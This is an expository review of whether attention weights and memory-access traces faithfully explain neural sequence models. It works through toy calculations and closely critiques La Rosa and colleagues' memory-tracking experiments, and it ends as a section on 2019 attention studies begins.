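# Memory-access traces and attention weights as explanations of sequence models

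## What does a sequence model read, and when does a record of it explain the output?

A sequence model is a neural network that computes an output from an ordered series of items. For example, it might translate the words of a sentence or choose the next move from the steps of a walk through a maze. Many sequence models store a vector (a list of numbers) for each item they have processed. For every prediction, such a model computes a weight for each stored vector, and the weight determines how much of that vector goes into the result. This operation is a read, also called attention or a memory access depending on the architecture. A trace records which input positions or memory cells the model read while computing an output, and with what weight.

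A trace can be accurate without explaining a model's output. Suppose a model labels a film review negative, and nearly all of the attention weight sits on the word "dreadful". Inferring that the word produced the label takes several steps, and some of them can fail. To see where they can fail, we need some detail about what these models compute.

### Tokens, hidden states and recurrent networks

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used a shared list of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. The paper's base model turns each token into a vector of 512 learned numbers, called its embedding.

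A recurrent network takes the embeddings one at a time and carries a hidden state along, an internal vector that it updates at each step. In symbols, h(t) = f(x(t), h(t−1)): the new hidden state depends on the current input and on the previous hidden state. The trouble is that the influence of an early input tends to vanish or explode as the updates pile up. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to deal with this. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, boil the idea down to one line: state(t+1) = state(t) + g × input(t), where g is a gate that the network computes from the context. When g is near zero, the state stays as it was, so the network can hold on to something for a long time. (Real LSTMs also have a gate for forgetting.)

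Early neural translation systems used one recurrent network, the encoder, to compress the source sentence into a single vector, and another, the decoder, to generate the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck. They kept the encoder's hidden state at every source word and let the decoder read from all of these states each time it produced a word. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) on an English-to-French test set from 17.82 to 26.75.

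### A read is a weighted sum

That system reads in three steps. A small network compares the decoder's current state with each stored vector to give that vector a score. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The model then multiplies each stored vector by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose three items, A, B and C, have scores 2, 1 and 0. The softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, then divides each result by their total, 11.11, to get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Let the value vectors, the contents that the items supply when the model reads them, be (3, 0) for A, (0, 2) for B and (0, 1) for C. The read returns 0.67 × (3, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 2) + 0.09 × (0, 1), or roughly (2.0, 0.58), and everything after the read receives only this blend.

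Two properties of the softmax matter when interpreting the weights. First, each weight depends on the scores of all the items, so adding a fourth item with a score of 2 lowers A's weight from 0.67 to 0.40 although nothing about A has changed. Second, the weights must sum to one, so the items still receive a total weight of one even when none of them is useful to the model.

Bahdanau and colleagues ran one recurrent network over the sentence forwards and another backwards, and joined their hidden states at each word. Each stored item is therefore a vector that carries information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words near its position. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) argue in *Staying True to Your Word* that, in text classifiers of the same general design, the attention weight therefore belongs to the word in its context. Reading it as the importance of the word alone is an extra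 assumption, and a heat-map that colours single words makes it easy to read the weight that way.

### Reading from an external memory

Some networks have an external memory, a matrix of cells separate from the hidden state. A controller, often an LSTM, issues the reads and writes. In the Neural Turing Machine of Graves and colleagues, the controller emits a read weighting w over the cells, with non-negative entries that sum to one, and gets back the read vector

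r = Σ w(i) M(i),

where M(i) is the content of cell i. It is the same weighted sum as before, with cells in place of words. The weights can even come about in the same way. The controller emits a key vector, the system computes the cosine similarity between the key and each cell, multiplies it by a number called the key strength, and applies a softmax. Similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0 with a key strength of 2 give the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the example above. Double the key strength, and the weights sharpen to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

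Memory read weights are harder to interpret than attention weights. A translation model stores one vector per source word, so an attention weight points to a place in the sentence. But a memory cell holds whatever the controller wrote into it, possibly over several steps, so a person can't interpret a read weight on cell 17 without knowing what was written there and when. A usable memory trace therefore needs a log of the writes as well. A high read weight also doesn't always reflect a match in content, because the Neural Turing Machine can take its weighting from the previous step and shift it by one cell, which is useful for stepping through a list.

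A recurrent controller also has its own memory, its hidden state. Graves and colleagues compare this hidden state to the registers in a computer's processor and the external memory to its RAM. Information can reach the output through the hidden state without any read from the external memory, so a record of memory reads will not show it.

The number of cells a single read touches depends partly on the model's design. A softmax gives every cell some weight, however small. Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, kept only the few largest weights, typically four or eight, and set the others to zero. They did this for speed, but it also makes the trace much shorter.

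### What changes in a transformer

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which has no recurrence. The model computes three vectors from the current hidden state at each position: a query, a key and a value. The score for reading position i from position t is the dot product of t's query with i's key, divided by the square root of the key's dimension. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the read is the sum of the value vectors multiplied by these weights. This differs from the familiar read only in using separate vectors to determine the weight (the key) and supply the content (the value).

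The first change for a trace is the number of reads. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own weights. The original translation model has eight heads per attention block, with one block in each of its six encoder layers and two in each of its six decoder layers, so a single translation produces 144 separate tables of weights. One heat-map from such a model shows either a single chosen table or an average over many.

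Above the first layer, the vector that a head reads at position i already contains information that heads in lower layers added from other positions. With each layer, the vector reflects more of the context and less of the word at position i.

Then there is the residual path. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes a layer's work at one position as a sum:

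new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update.

The feed-forward part is a small network that processes each position on its own. The old hidden state passes through the addition unchanged, so a read only adds to it. The final position, from which the model predicts the next token, keeps its own token's information even if no head puts weight on that position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) splits the attention update further, into one contribution per head, so a large weight in one head may belong to a small term in a long sum.

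*Sightline* (2026) points out that in a pure transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information from one token position to another. A trace of the attention weights can therefore rule out a position's influence on the output if every chain of reads from that position to the output includes a weight of exactly zero. Ordinary softmax weights never reach exactly zero, but some models set them to zero outside a sliding window of nearby tokens. This inference fails in hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers (a kind of recurrence), because those layers also carry information between positions but produce no attention weights.

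### Why people hoped that traces would explain

Bahdanau and colleagues drew their weights as grids, with source words on one side and translated words on the other, and called this an "intuitive way to inspect" how the two sentences line up. The grids look sensible. For "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne", the heavy weight jumps over two words to "Area" and then steps back one word at a time. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that, as a side benefit, "self-attention could yield more interpretable models". Researchers who built networks with external memory had similar hopes. In *Differentiable neural computers*, Wayne and Graves (2016) report that they could analyse how their network answered questions about family trees and other structures by plotting which memory locations the controller read for each answer.

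A large part of the appeal of traces was that they take little extra computation. The usual alternative is to compute an attribution, a score meant to measure how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) lists the common methods: leave out a token and see how far the prediction moves, take the gradient of the output with respect to the input, or fit a simpler model around the prediction. One of the paper's datasets consists of hospital records averaging 2,180 words, so scoring every word of an average record by omission would take about two thousand extra runs of the model. A trace takes no extra runs, since the model computes the weights anyway. *Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking* (La Rosa, Capobianco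 and Nardi, 2020) turns the reads and writes of a memory network into explanations. It describes the added running time as negligible, because the processing in its simplest form is a summation and a lookup. The method also works while the sequence is still coming in.

The other attraction of a trace was that its weights are exact. They are the numbers by which the network multiplied its stored vectors, whereas a surrogate model fitted afterward may be wrong about the network it imitates. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because people usually want more from an explanation than the weights.

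### Three claims that a trace might support

Someone who points to a weight of 0.67 on item A could be asserting any of the following:

- The model read A.
- A changed the output.
- A is why the output came out as it did.

The trace shows that the model read A, more or less by definition. But A is a vector at a position, and it may hold much besides the word there. A softmax also puts some weight on every position, so anyone using the trace has to decide how much weight counts as reading.

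Determining whether A changed the output requires comparing it with what the model would have produced otherwise, but a trace records only one run. In the three-item example, the read returned (2.0, 0.58). Suppose that the next layer uses only the second number. A has the largest weight by far, but its value vector is (3, 0), so it contributes only to the number that the next layer ignores. If we replace A's value vector with zeros and leave the weights alone, the read becomes (0, 0.58) and the output is identical. A's content therefore made no difference to the output, even though the model read A more than B and C together.

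In this toy case, deleting A from the sequence raises the softmax weights on B and C to 0.73 and 0.27, and the second number rises from 0.58 to 1.73. A's presence therefore did affect the output, by reducing the weights on B and C. The claim "A changed the output" is incomplete unless it specifies what replaces A.

La Rosa and colleagues' network adds the output of its LSTM controller to a transformed copy of what it read from memory. They note that in a maze task, the network can sometimes ignore the memory's contribution in favour of the LSTM's. When that happens, the list of most-read cells is still an accurate record of what the network read, but it doesn't explain the move.

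Showing that A is *why* the model produced its output requires still more evidence. Take another example from Bahdanau and colleagues, the phrase "the man", which their model translated as "l'homme". While producing "l'", the model put weight on both "the" and "man". This is reassuring, because the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun. Suppose further that swapping "man" for another noun changes the article, which shows that "man" affected the output. The network could still have either learned the French rule about silent h and vowels or merely seen "the man" become "l'homme" many times in training. Both possibilities fit the same weights and the same result of the swap, but the model would handle a rare noun differently in each case, and people want an explanation in order to predict that sort of behaviour.

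A single number per word also leaves out how words combine. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe that using heat-maps as explanations assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent, an assumption they decline to endorse. One reason to doubt it is that "not" makes a verdict favourable next to "bad" and unfavourable next to "good", so no fixed amount of importance for "not" captures its effect.

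### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg also supply the terms that most later work uses. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. A text generator trained on human-written justifications will produce plausible reasons for a classifier's decisions, but those reasons may have nothing to do with the classifier. If a model sorts medical records by a quirk in how one ward formats its notes, a faithful explanation would highlight the formatting, which a doctor would find implausible as a reason.

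They consider an explanation dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but doesn't reflect that reasoning, the judge would have been better off without an explanation.

So asking people whether an explanation looks right doesn't test its faithfulness, and neither does checking whether it helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heat-maps, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with how the model decided. They also rule out scoring explanations against human-provided correct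 answers, because a good method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility is hard to maintain. Tutek and Šnajder, writing in the same year as Jacovi and Goldberg, begin with the same idea of faithfulness as the true reasoning behind a decision. To make it more precise, they imagine an oracle that divides the words of a text into relevant and irrelevant ones, where relevance is "defined by the judgment of a human reading the text". Attention would then be faithful if it put most of its weight on the relevant words. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, that is a definition of plausibility. Under it, a model that relied on a spurious cue would count as unfaithful even if its attention showed that reliance.

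Jacovi and Goldberg give attention as an example of a mechanism that people took to be interpretable by design. They want such claims to pass the same tests as explanations constructed afterwards. The most common test is erasure, which removes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. Erasure gives direct evidence of whether an item changed the output, but only indirect evidence of why.

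They do not expect any method to be faithful for every input. An explanation approximates what the model did, so it loses information and will diverge from the model's actual process for some inputs. A determined critic can therefore nearly always find a counterexample, and every method would end up being called unfaithful. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering, or for some regions of the input space but not others.

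This seems right, but we can't infer the gap's size from the fact that it must exist somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg give no threshold for "sufficiently faithful" and leave the formal criteria as a challenge to the field. It also matters whether faithfulness is assessed across many inputs or for a single one. A developer looking for bugs can use an explanation that holds for most inputs, but the judge needs to know whether it holds for the particular defendant.

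## How does memory tracking turn reads into an explanation, and how well did it work?

Early explanations from memory reads were little more than printed attention weights. In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) trained a network to answer questions about short synthetic stories. The network stores each sentence as a vector and turns the question into another vector, u. It uses u to read from the stored sentences, adds the result to u, and reads again with the updated u. They call each round a hop, and most of their story experiments used three.

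In one story, John takes some milk and later moves to the hallway, and the network is asked where the milk is. It puts a weight of 0.88 on "John took the milk there" in the first hop and 1.00 in the second, then 1.00 on "John moved to the hallway" in the third. In another story, the question is what colour Greg is. The largest weight moves from "Greg is a frog" (0.76) to "Brian is a frog" (0.98) to "Brian is yellow" (1.00), which is how a person would work out the answer.

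The dataset labels the sentences that a reader needs for each answer, and the match is impressive because the network never saw those labels during training. Matching human labels makes the weights plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful. On questions that need two supporting sentences, a network with one hop got 62.0% wrong and a network with two hops got 15.6% wrong, so the second read matters for these questions. We can't tell from these error rates whether the sentence with weight 0.88 determined the answer about the milk.

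Sukhbaatar and colleagues also trained the network to predict the next word of a text and averaged its read weights over a test set. Some hops concentrated on the most recent words, and others spread their weight over the entire memory. These averages show where each hop usually reads, but they can't explain any single prediction.

Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) introduced the differentiable neural computer (DNC) in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*. The plots of reads for family-tree questions come from this model. "Differentiable" means that every memory operation is smooth, so gradient-based training can teach the network what to store and when to read it.

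Other researchers soon treated plots of a network's memory as evidence of what it had learned. In *Memory Augmented Control Networks*, Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2017) put a DNC inside an agent that had to explore a dead-end tunnel and come back out. The memory barely changed while the agent walked in, but it changed when the agent saw the end of the tunnel, when it left, and when it turned towards its goal. They concluded that the network had learned the tunnel's spatial structure. The plot fits that conclusion, but it doesn't show whether the agent's later moves depended on what the network stored at those moments.

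### Reads and writes in the differentiable neural computer

The DNC reads as the Neural Turing Machine does, with a weighted sum over cells. For a write, as Khan and colleagues restate the equations, it needs a write weighting w over the cells, an erase vector e and a write vector v that holds the new content. For entry j of cell i,

new M(i, j) = old M(i, j) × (1 − w(i) × e(j)) + w(i) × v(j).

If w(i) and e(j) are both 1, the new content replaces the old. If w(i) is 0.5 and e(j) is 1, the cell holds half of its old content plus half of the new, so its content no longer comes from a single input.

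Three mechanisms produce the weightings. Content-based addressing, which the DNC uses for both reads and writes, gives more weight to cells that resemble a key vector. Allocation directs writes towards free cells. Temporal linkage records the order of writes, so the controller can read cells in the order it filled them. The vectors the DNC reads at one step become part of the controller's input at the next.

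### A computer that is easier to trace

La Rosa and colleagues built their explanation method on a simplified DNC. They first addressed overwriting by removing content-based addressing from the writes, so that allocation alone determined which cell to write to. With content-based writes, the network can update a cell that already holds something similar, so several facts about the same character may end up in one cell. If the network then reads that cell, we can't tell which sentence it was retrieving.

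Allocation depends on a usage value u(i) for each cell, which starts at zero and grows by the write weight whenever the network writes there:

new u(i) = old u(i) + w(i).

To allocate, the network sorts the cells from least to most used. The allocation weight a(i) of a cell is its free share, 1 − u(i), multiplied by the usages of all the cells before it in this order. The write weight is then w(i) = g × a(i), where g is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much the network writes at this step.

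If three cells have usages of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, the least-used cell comes first and gets a weight of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The next gets (1 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.1, and the full cell gets (1 − 1.0) × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0. In the original order, the allocation weights are 0, 0.1 and 0.8. With the gate fully open, the usages become 1.0, 0.6 and 1.0.

When the memory still has an empty cell, the rule gives that cell a weight of 1 and all the others 0, because the empty cell comes first in the order and its usage of zero is a factor in every later product. So each step writes to a fresh cell until none is left, and the log of writes pairs each cell with one step of the input. This only works if the memory is large enough. La Rosa and colleagues used 50 cells for a maze with a 25-step corridor and 512 cells for stories of four sentences.

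La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2021), in *A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*, explain why they also stopped feeding the read vectors back into the controller. With that loop, the controller's state at each step would depend on what it had just read as well as on the input so far, and the network would write this mixture into the next cell. They also expected the loop to make consecutive reads return to the same cells. They dropped temporal linkage because it slowed training and lowered performance in their tests.

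The method therefore explains a network designed for the purpose. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, La Rosa (2024) leaves the full DNC out of the comparison because he expects it to perform better than the simplified one. He also reports that training takes more than twice as long as for the plain LSTM. The explanations take little computation, but only once this network has been trained.

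### From a log of reads to a ranking

The explanation module keeps two logs. At each step of the input, it records every cell whose write weight is above the mean over all cells. In the three-cell example the mean is 0.3, so the module would record only the cell with weight 0.8. When the network makes its prediction, the module records the cells with the highest read weights, up to a fixed number that La Rosa and colleagues call Nc. It then looks up which input was written to each of those cells.

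For stories, the module counts reads per sentence. In a small example from a blog post by La Rosa and colleagues, a story has eight words: three in the first sentence, two in the second, one in the third and two in the fourth. Cell 1 holds the first word, cell 2 the second, and so on. While the network processes the ending it will choose, its most-read cells are 2, 3, 5, 1, 5 and 7. The first sentence therefore gets three reads, the second two, the third none and the fourth one, so the first ranks as the best explanation and the third as the worst.

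The count ignores the size of the weights, so a cell that barely makes the top ten adds as much to its sentence's score as the cell with the largest weight. Long sentences also have an advantage because they occupy more cells. In the example, the first sentence got three reads for three words and the second got two reads for two words, so dividing each count by sentence length would produce a tie.

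For a story that begins "Neil took a ferry to the island of Sicily", the model correctly chose the ending in which Neil enjoyed Sicily, and 87.2% of the recorded reads went to that first sentence. The reads are more puzzling for a story about Earl, who wakes up early to make coffee because he wants to be alert for work. The aroma wakes his roommates, and they want to make coffee too. The model correctly picked "All of his roommates made coffee", but 95.7% of the reads went to the two sentences about Earl, none to the one about the aroma, and 4.2% to the one that states what the roommates wanted. Either the model got the right answer for an odd reason or the ranking is wrong about what the model used, and we can't tell which from the trace alone.

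In another story, Tim plays with his kites instead of studying for a test. The model predicted that Tim would ace the test, and the sentence about the kites received 56.8% of the reads. This helps a developer because it suggests that the model had access to the decisive sentence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. However, the trace doesn't show how the model got from the kites to a good grade.

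### The maze

La Rosa and colleagues first tried the method on a task where they knew which input mattered. In a T-maze, an agent walks down a corridor and must turn north or south at the end. In their version, each of the 25 corridor steps shows a symbol for north or south. Only one of these symbols is correct, and the agent is told at the start which step shows it. The team trained ten agents by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one.

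They then checked whether the cell for the relevant step was among the two most-read cells when the agent reached the junction. They allowed two because the agent might read the starting position just as often. This matching accuracy never fell below 60%, while picking two of 25 steps at random would include the relevant one 8% of the time.

The maze is a better test than agreement with a human label, because an agent that keeps winning must have used the relevant symbol. However, the LSTM's hidden state can also carry the symbol to the junction, so the agent may not have used the memory cell. La Rosa and colleagues give this as one reason the matching accuracy varies between runs. They also observe that matching accuracy rises with reward during training, and suggest that the agent improves as it learns to use the stored symbol. That may be right, but any two measures that improve with training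 will rise together. A more direct test would have been to blank the most-read cell at the junction and see whether the agent still turned correctly, but they do not report one.

### Choosing the end of a story

Most of the evidence comes from the Story Cloze Test, a benchmark in which a model reads four sentences and picks the more sensible of two endings. The simplified DNC chose correctly in 72.1% of test stories, compared with 50% for guessing. This matched the score of an earlier LSTM system by Mihaylov and Frank.

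To make the network rely on its memory, La Rosa and colleagues randomly zeroed parts of the controller's direct output during training, a technique called bypass dropout. After training, they set all of that output to zero, so only the read vectors reached the final layer. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%.

So the read vectors are enough for nearly the same accuracy, but this doesn't show that the full network needs them. An LSTM without external memory can also reach 72.1%, so the read vectors and the direct output may well carry much the same information. The paper doesn't report the reverse experiment, zeroing the read vectors and keeping the direct output. The accuracies also don't show how many individual choices changed. With two endings to choose from, accuracies of 72.1% and 68.8% are possible if the choices differ in anywhere from 3.3% to 59.1% of the stories.

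Next they tested the ranking by replacing the whole story with the most-read sentence, the least-read sentence or a random one, using Nc = 10. They recorded how often the model chose the same ending as it had with the whole story, whether or not that ending was correct.

| Sentence given to the model | Training set | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most read | 66.0% | 73.3% | 63.8% |
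| Random | 57.5% | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| Least read | 51.3% | 53.3% | 53.6% |

The results are in the hoped-for order in all three sets, so the most-read sentence carries more of the information the model used than a random sentence does. This tests faithfulness because it compares the model with itself.

On the test set, however, the most-read sentence beats a random one by only 8.2 percentage points. The ranking of the other three sentences seems to carry very little information. If the random sentence came evenly from all four positions, the two middle sentences must have reproduced the choice about 52.5% of the time on average, slightly less often than the least-read sentence.

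It would also help to know how often the model repeats its choice with no story at all, which La Rosa and colleagues don't report. A model that prefers certain endings for their wording will often make the same choice whatever sentence it gets. There is a hint in another of their experiments, where a network with random, untrained weights repeated its own choice 56.0% of the time from the most-read sentence and 55.4% from the least-read one. The trained network's rates for random and least-read sentences are no higher than that.

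### How many reads to count

The ranking depends on Nc, the number of cells that count as read at each step. On the development set, the rate at which a single sentence reproduced the model's choice varied with Nc as follows.

| Cells counted as read | Most-read sentence | Least-read sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 75.6% | 60.0% |
| Top 5 | 75.6% | 60.0% |
| Top 10 | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Top 25 | 71.1% | 40.0% |
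| All above the median | 40.0% | 48.9% |

La Rosa and colleagues attribute the pattern to which reads enter the log. With a small Nc, the log contains only the cells with the largest weights, which dominate the read vector, so the top sentence is a good choice. But these cells often come from one or two sentences, which leaves all the others with zero reads, and picking the worst among them is close to random. With Nc = 25, nearly every sentence appears in the log, so a sentence with few reads stands out, but the choice of top sentence is noisier.

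In the last row, where every cell above the median counts as read, the sentence ranked best reproduces the choice less often than the one ranked worst. This happens because the many tiny weights together outweigh the few large ones. Deciding which cells a network read from a softmax memory without a strict threshold could therefore produce a misleading ranking.

The smaller differences in this table deserve little trust. Every figure is a multiple of 1/45, as they would be if they were counts out of 45 stories, although the paper describes them as averages over ten runs. If so, the gap between 75.6% and 73.3% is one story, and the drop from 60.0% to 40.0% for the least-read sentence is nine stories.

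In their 2021 paper, La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that changing how the module tracks the memory can change the explanation, and that they have no general rule for choosing Nc. They recommend tuning it on a validation set or setting it from prior knowledge of the task. That is workable for a developer with a test set, but any particular explanation is still hard to defend, because another reasonable value of Nc might lead to a different sentence being chosen.

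### The comparison with LIME

LIME removes words from the input, measures how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the changes. La Rosa and colleagues ran it on the same network, where it took about 15 minutes per story, compared with a few seconds for memory tracking. LIME also gave a different kind of explanation, with nearly all of the weight on words in the two endings and weights close to zero on the words of the story itself.

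They count this against LIME, since they wanted to know which sentence of the story led to the choice. LIME also treats words as independent, which is a poor assumption for text. But LIME may have been roughly right, and the wording of the endings may have mattered more to this model than anything in the story. The memory tracker could not have found this, because they set it up to rank only the four story sentences, and the shares it assigns add up to 100% however little those sentences matter. The ferry sentence's 87.2% is its share of the recorded reads and doesn't measure how much the story as a whole contributed.

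La Rosa argues in the thesis that the tracker is more flexible here. Counting reads of cells that hold words from the endings would give an answer like LIME's, whereas making LIME score whole sentences would require many altered stories that still make sense. That seems fair, but neither the paper nor the thesis tests LIME with one sentence at a time. The researchers could have added up LIME's small weights within each sentence and checked whether the top sentence reproduced the model's choice more than 63.8% of the time, but they rejected the sums as unreliable because the weights were so small. The comparison therefore shows that memory tracking is faster and answers a different question, but not which method is more faithful.

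### Random weights and shuffled labels

La Rosa and colleagues ran two further checks, adapted from work by Adebayo and colleagues on explanations of image classifiers. Both assume that an explanation should change if the model has learned nothing or has learned something else.

One of these checks used the untrained network mentioned above. That network chose the correct ending 50.8% of the time, and its most-read and least-read sentences reproduced its choices equally well. The difference between most-read and least-read sentences in the trained network must therefore come from what the network learned, so memory tracking passes this check, though the check is not demanding.

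For the other check, they shuffled the correct answers in the training data and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95% of these partly wrong labels. It chose correctly 58.6% of the time on the original test set, because some shuffled labels happened to be right. The ranking then reversed, with the least-read sentence reproducing the network's choice 62.8% of the time and the most-read sentence 51.8%.

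They see this as confirmation that the method depends on what the model learned, and suggest that a network trained on wrong answers learns to pick the ending least similar to what it reads from memory. That may be right, but the result is still a problem for the method. The test compares the network with its own earlier choice, so it shouldn't matter whether the training labels were correct. If a network relies on the sentence it reads most, that sentence should reproduce even a badly trained network's choices, but here the ranking was backwards.

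The reason is probably that the reads measure similarity rather than influence. The network reads the cells most similar to its current key, and La Rosa and colleagues assume that the chosen ending will resemble the relevant parts of the story. In a network that has learned to prefer the matching ending, the cells most similar to the key also influence the choice, but this seems not to have held in the network with shuffled labels. Anyone who applies memory tracking to a new model would need to check whether it holds there, which the trace alone can't show.

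### Are the selected sentences prime implicants?

La Rosa and colleagues conclude that the best sentences are "prime implicants" of the prediction, and they repeat the claim in 2021. In logic, an implicant is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the output, whatever the rest of the input is. It is prime if no smaller part of it would still guarantee the output.

Suppose a bank's program approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor, or has both a steady job and no debts. For a 40-year-old applicant with a steady job, no debts and no guarantor, the job and the absence of debts form a prime implicant, because together they guarantee approval whatever else is true, and neither would be enough alone. Adding the applicant's age gives a set that still guarantees approval but is no longer prime.

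By this definition the claim fails. In 36.2% of the test stories, the model switched to the other ending when it saw only the best sentence, so the sentence did not guarantee the model's choice. The remaining 63.8% don't establish a guarantee either, because the model saw the sentence alone, and a guarantee would have to hold for every story that contains it. Some of the matches are also due to chance, since the model has only two endings to choose from. Calling the sentence "prime" would also require testing whether part of it would have done as well, and nobody tested this.

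The paper uses the term more loosely, for sentences that are "sufficient for the network to reproduce the inference". Even in that sense, the term describes an average tendency, not a property of each selected sentence. In the thesis, La Rosa calls the same percentages "fidelity", which is a better description.

According to the abstract, removing the selected sentences also changes the prediction. This is a separate claim because a sentence can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. If two sentences both support the same ending, either may be enough alone, so removing just one may not change the prediction. The paper reports how often one sentence alone reproduces the prediction, but not how often removing that sentence changes it.

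The 2021 discussion comes closest, with a single story. A friend plays a video game online, meets a nice boy there, talks to him every day and falls in love, and finally meets him in person. The model gave 88.95% to the ending in which they become a loving couple. The fourth sentence had 39% of the reads, the third 36% and the second 21%. La Rosa and colleagues edited these sentences and recorded the model's confidence in the same ending:

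- With "They never met in person" as the fourth sentence, it fell to 60.65%.
- With "They never talked again" as the third, it fell to 77.68%.
- With both edits it fell to 36.98%, and the model switched endings.
- With "One day, she played another game" as the second, it stayed at 88.95%.

The order of the effects matches the order of the reads, which is encouraging. But the sentences were edited rather than removed, and the new third and fourth sentences contradict the romance, so they add evidence for the other ending as well as taking evidence away. The new second sentence contradicts nothing, so we would expect it to have less effect whatever the trace looked like. It is also surprising that the confidence stayed the same to two decimal places, since the network's LSTM processes every word. Even putting a contradiction in the most-read sentence did not change the prediction, so that sentence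 was not necessary for the prediction in the one story where we can check.

### What a cell contains

The log of writes connects each cell to a word, but the cell holds a vector computed from the LSTM's hidden state at that step, which mixes the word with everything before it. When the network reads a cell written during the fourth sentence, it may be retrieving information from the first.

The problem is worse for later sentences, because the LSTM only runs forwards. Cells from the first sentence can't contain anything from later ones, so the reads of the ferry sentence, which comes first in Neil's story, point only to that sentence. The reads of Tim's kites are more ambiguous because they come from the fourth sentence, where each hidden state may also carry the information that Tim dislikes school and has a test on Friday.

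La Rosa and colleagues knew about the mixing, so they ranked whole sentences instead of single words. This helps when the mixing stays within a sentence, but not when it crosses sentences, since the LSTM carries its state from one sentence to the next. In the thesis, La Rosa reports that when the module scores single words, the highest scores can fall on later steps, such as the punctuation at the end of a sentence. A full stop is an unlikely reason for choosing an ending, but the hidden state at that step is computed from the whole sentence.

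Information can also bypass the memory through the hidden state. The network starts each ending from the LSTM state it had at the end of the story, so information from the story reaches the ending without any read. This route stayed open in the experiment that reduced accuracy to 68.8%. That experiment set the controller's direct output to zero, which blocks the last step to the prediction, but the controller's state still determines which cells the network reads. La Rosa and colleagues say that it is hard to know when the network isn't using its memory, and that bypass dropout only limits the problem. The thesis suggests using gradients to measure how much each read vector contributed. That might work, but part of the trace's original appeal was that it could be interpreted without a second method.

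La Rosa and colleagues considered tracing the LSTM directly, without an external memory, but decided against it. An LSTM merges each hidden state into the next and keeps no separate copies, so there are no individual reads to log. They could have saved copies of the earlier states and listed those most similar to the final state, but the LSTM never uses those copies, so the list would have no clear connection to the prediction.

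### What became of the idea

La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi next applied the idea to images instead of text with a module called Memory Wrap, which La Rosa describes at length in the thesis. Its memory holds other examples rather than earlier steps of the same input. For each batch of images to classify, the system picks 100 random training images, encodes each one separately and stores each code in its own cell. The network compares each new image with these cells, reads from them, and classifies the image using both what it read and the image's own code.

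In Memory Wrap, each cell comes from exactly one known image, which removes the mixing between cells and the need to choose Nc. Memory Wrap also replaces the softmax with sparsemax, a function that sets small weights to exactly zero, so the read leaves out cells with small weights. The explanation pairs the highest-weighted image that the network assigns to the same class as the new image with the highest-weighted one that it assigns to a different class. The second is meant to show what the network might have confused the new image with.

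La Rosa tested the weights by giving the network the highest-weighted image from the memory and checking whether it received the same class as the original input. For networks trained on 5,000 photographs of house numbers, the classes matched 94.47% of the time. The match rate was 69.94% for the image with the lowest weight above zero and 11.71% for a random image from the memory, which is about chance level with ten classes. These gaps are far wider than those for the stories.

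They measure something different, though. In the story test, the most-read sentence was used in place of the network's input. Here the most-read image is a separate picture that the network scores as similar to the input. A classifier can be expected to give similar pictures the same label, and it might do so even if the read had no effect on the original prediction. The classifier also receives the new image's own code directly, which La Rosa finds crucial for the best accuracy. A version of Memory Wrap without this connection, which classifies from the memory read alone, beat ordinary networks when all of them trained on small sets of house numbers, but did worse than them on photographs of animals and vehicles for two of the architectures he tried. That version's trace leaves out much less, because every prediction has to pass through the memory.

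## Do the most attended inputs matter most to the output?

Two studies from 2019 tested whether the inputs with the largest attention weights also have the largest effects on the output. Both used small, single-task text classifiers, far simpler than today's language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the attention layer and recorded whether the model's decision changed.

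### Two other measures of importance

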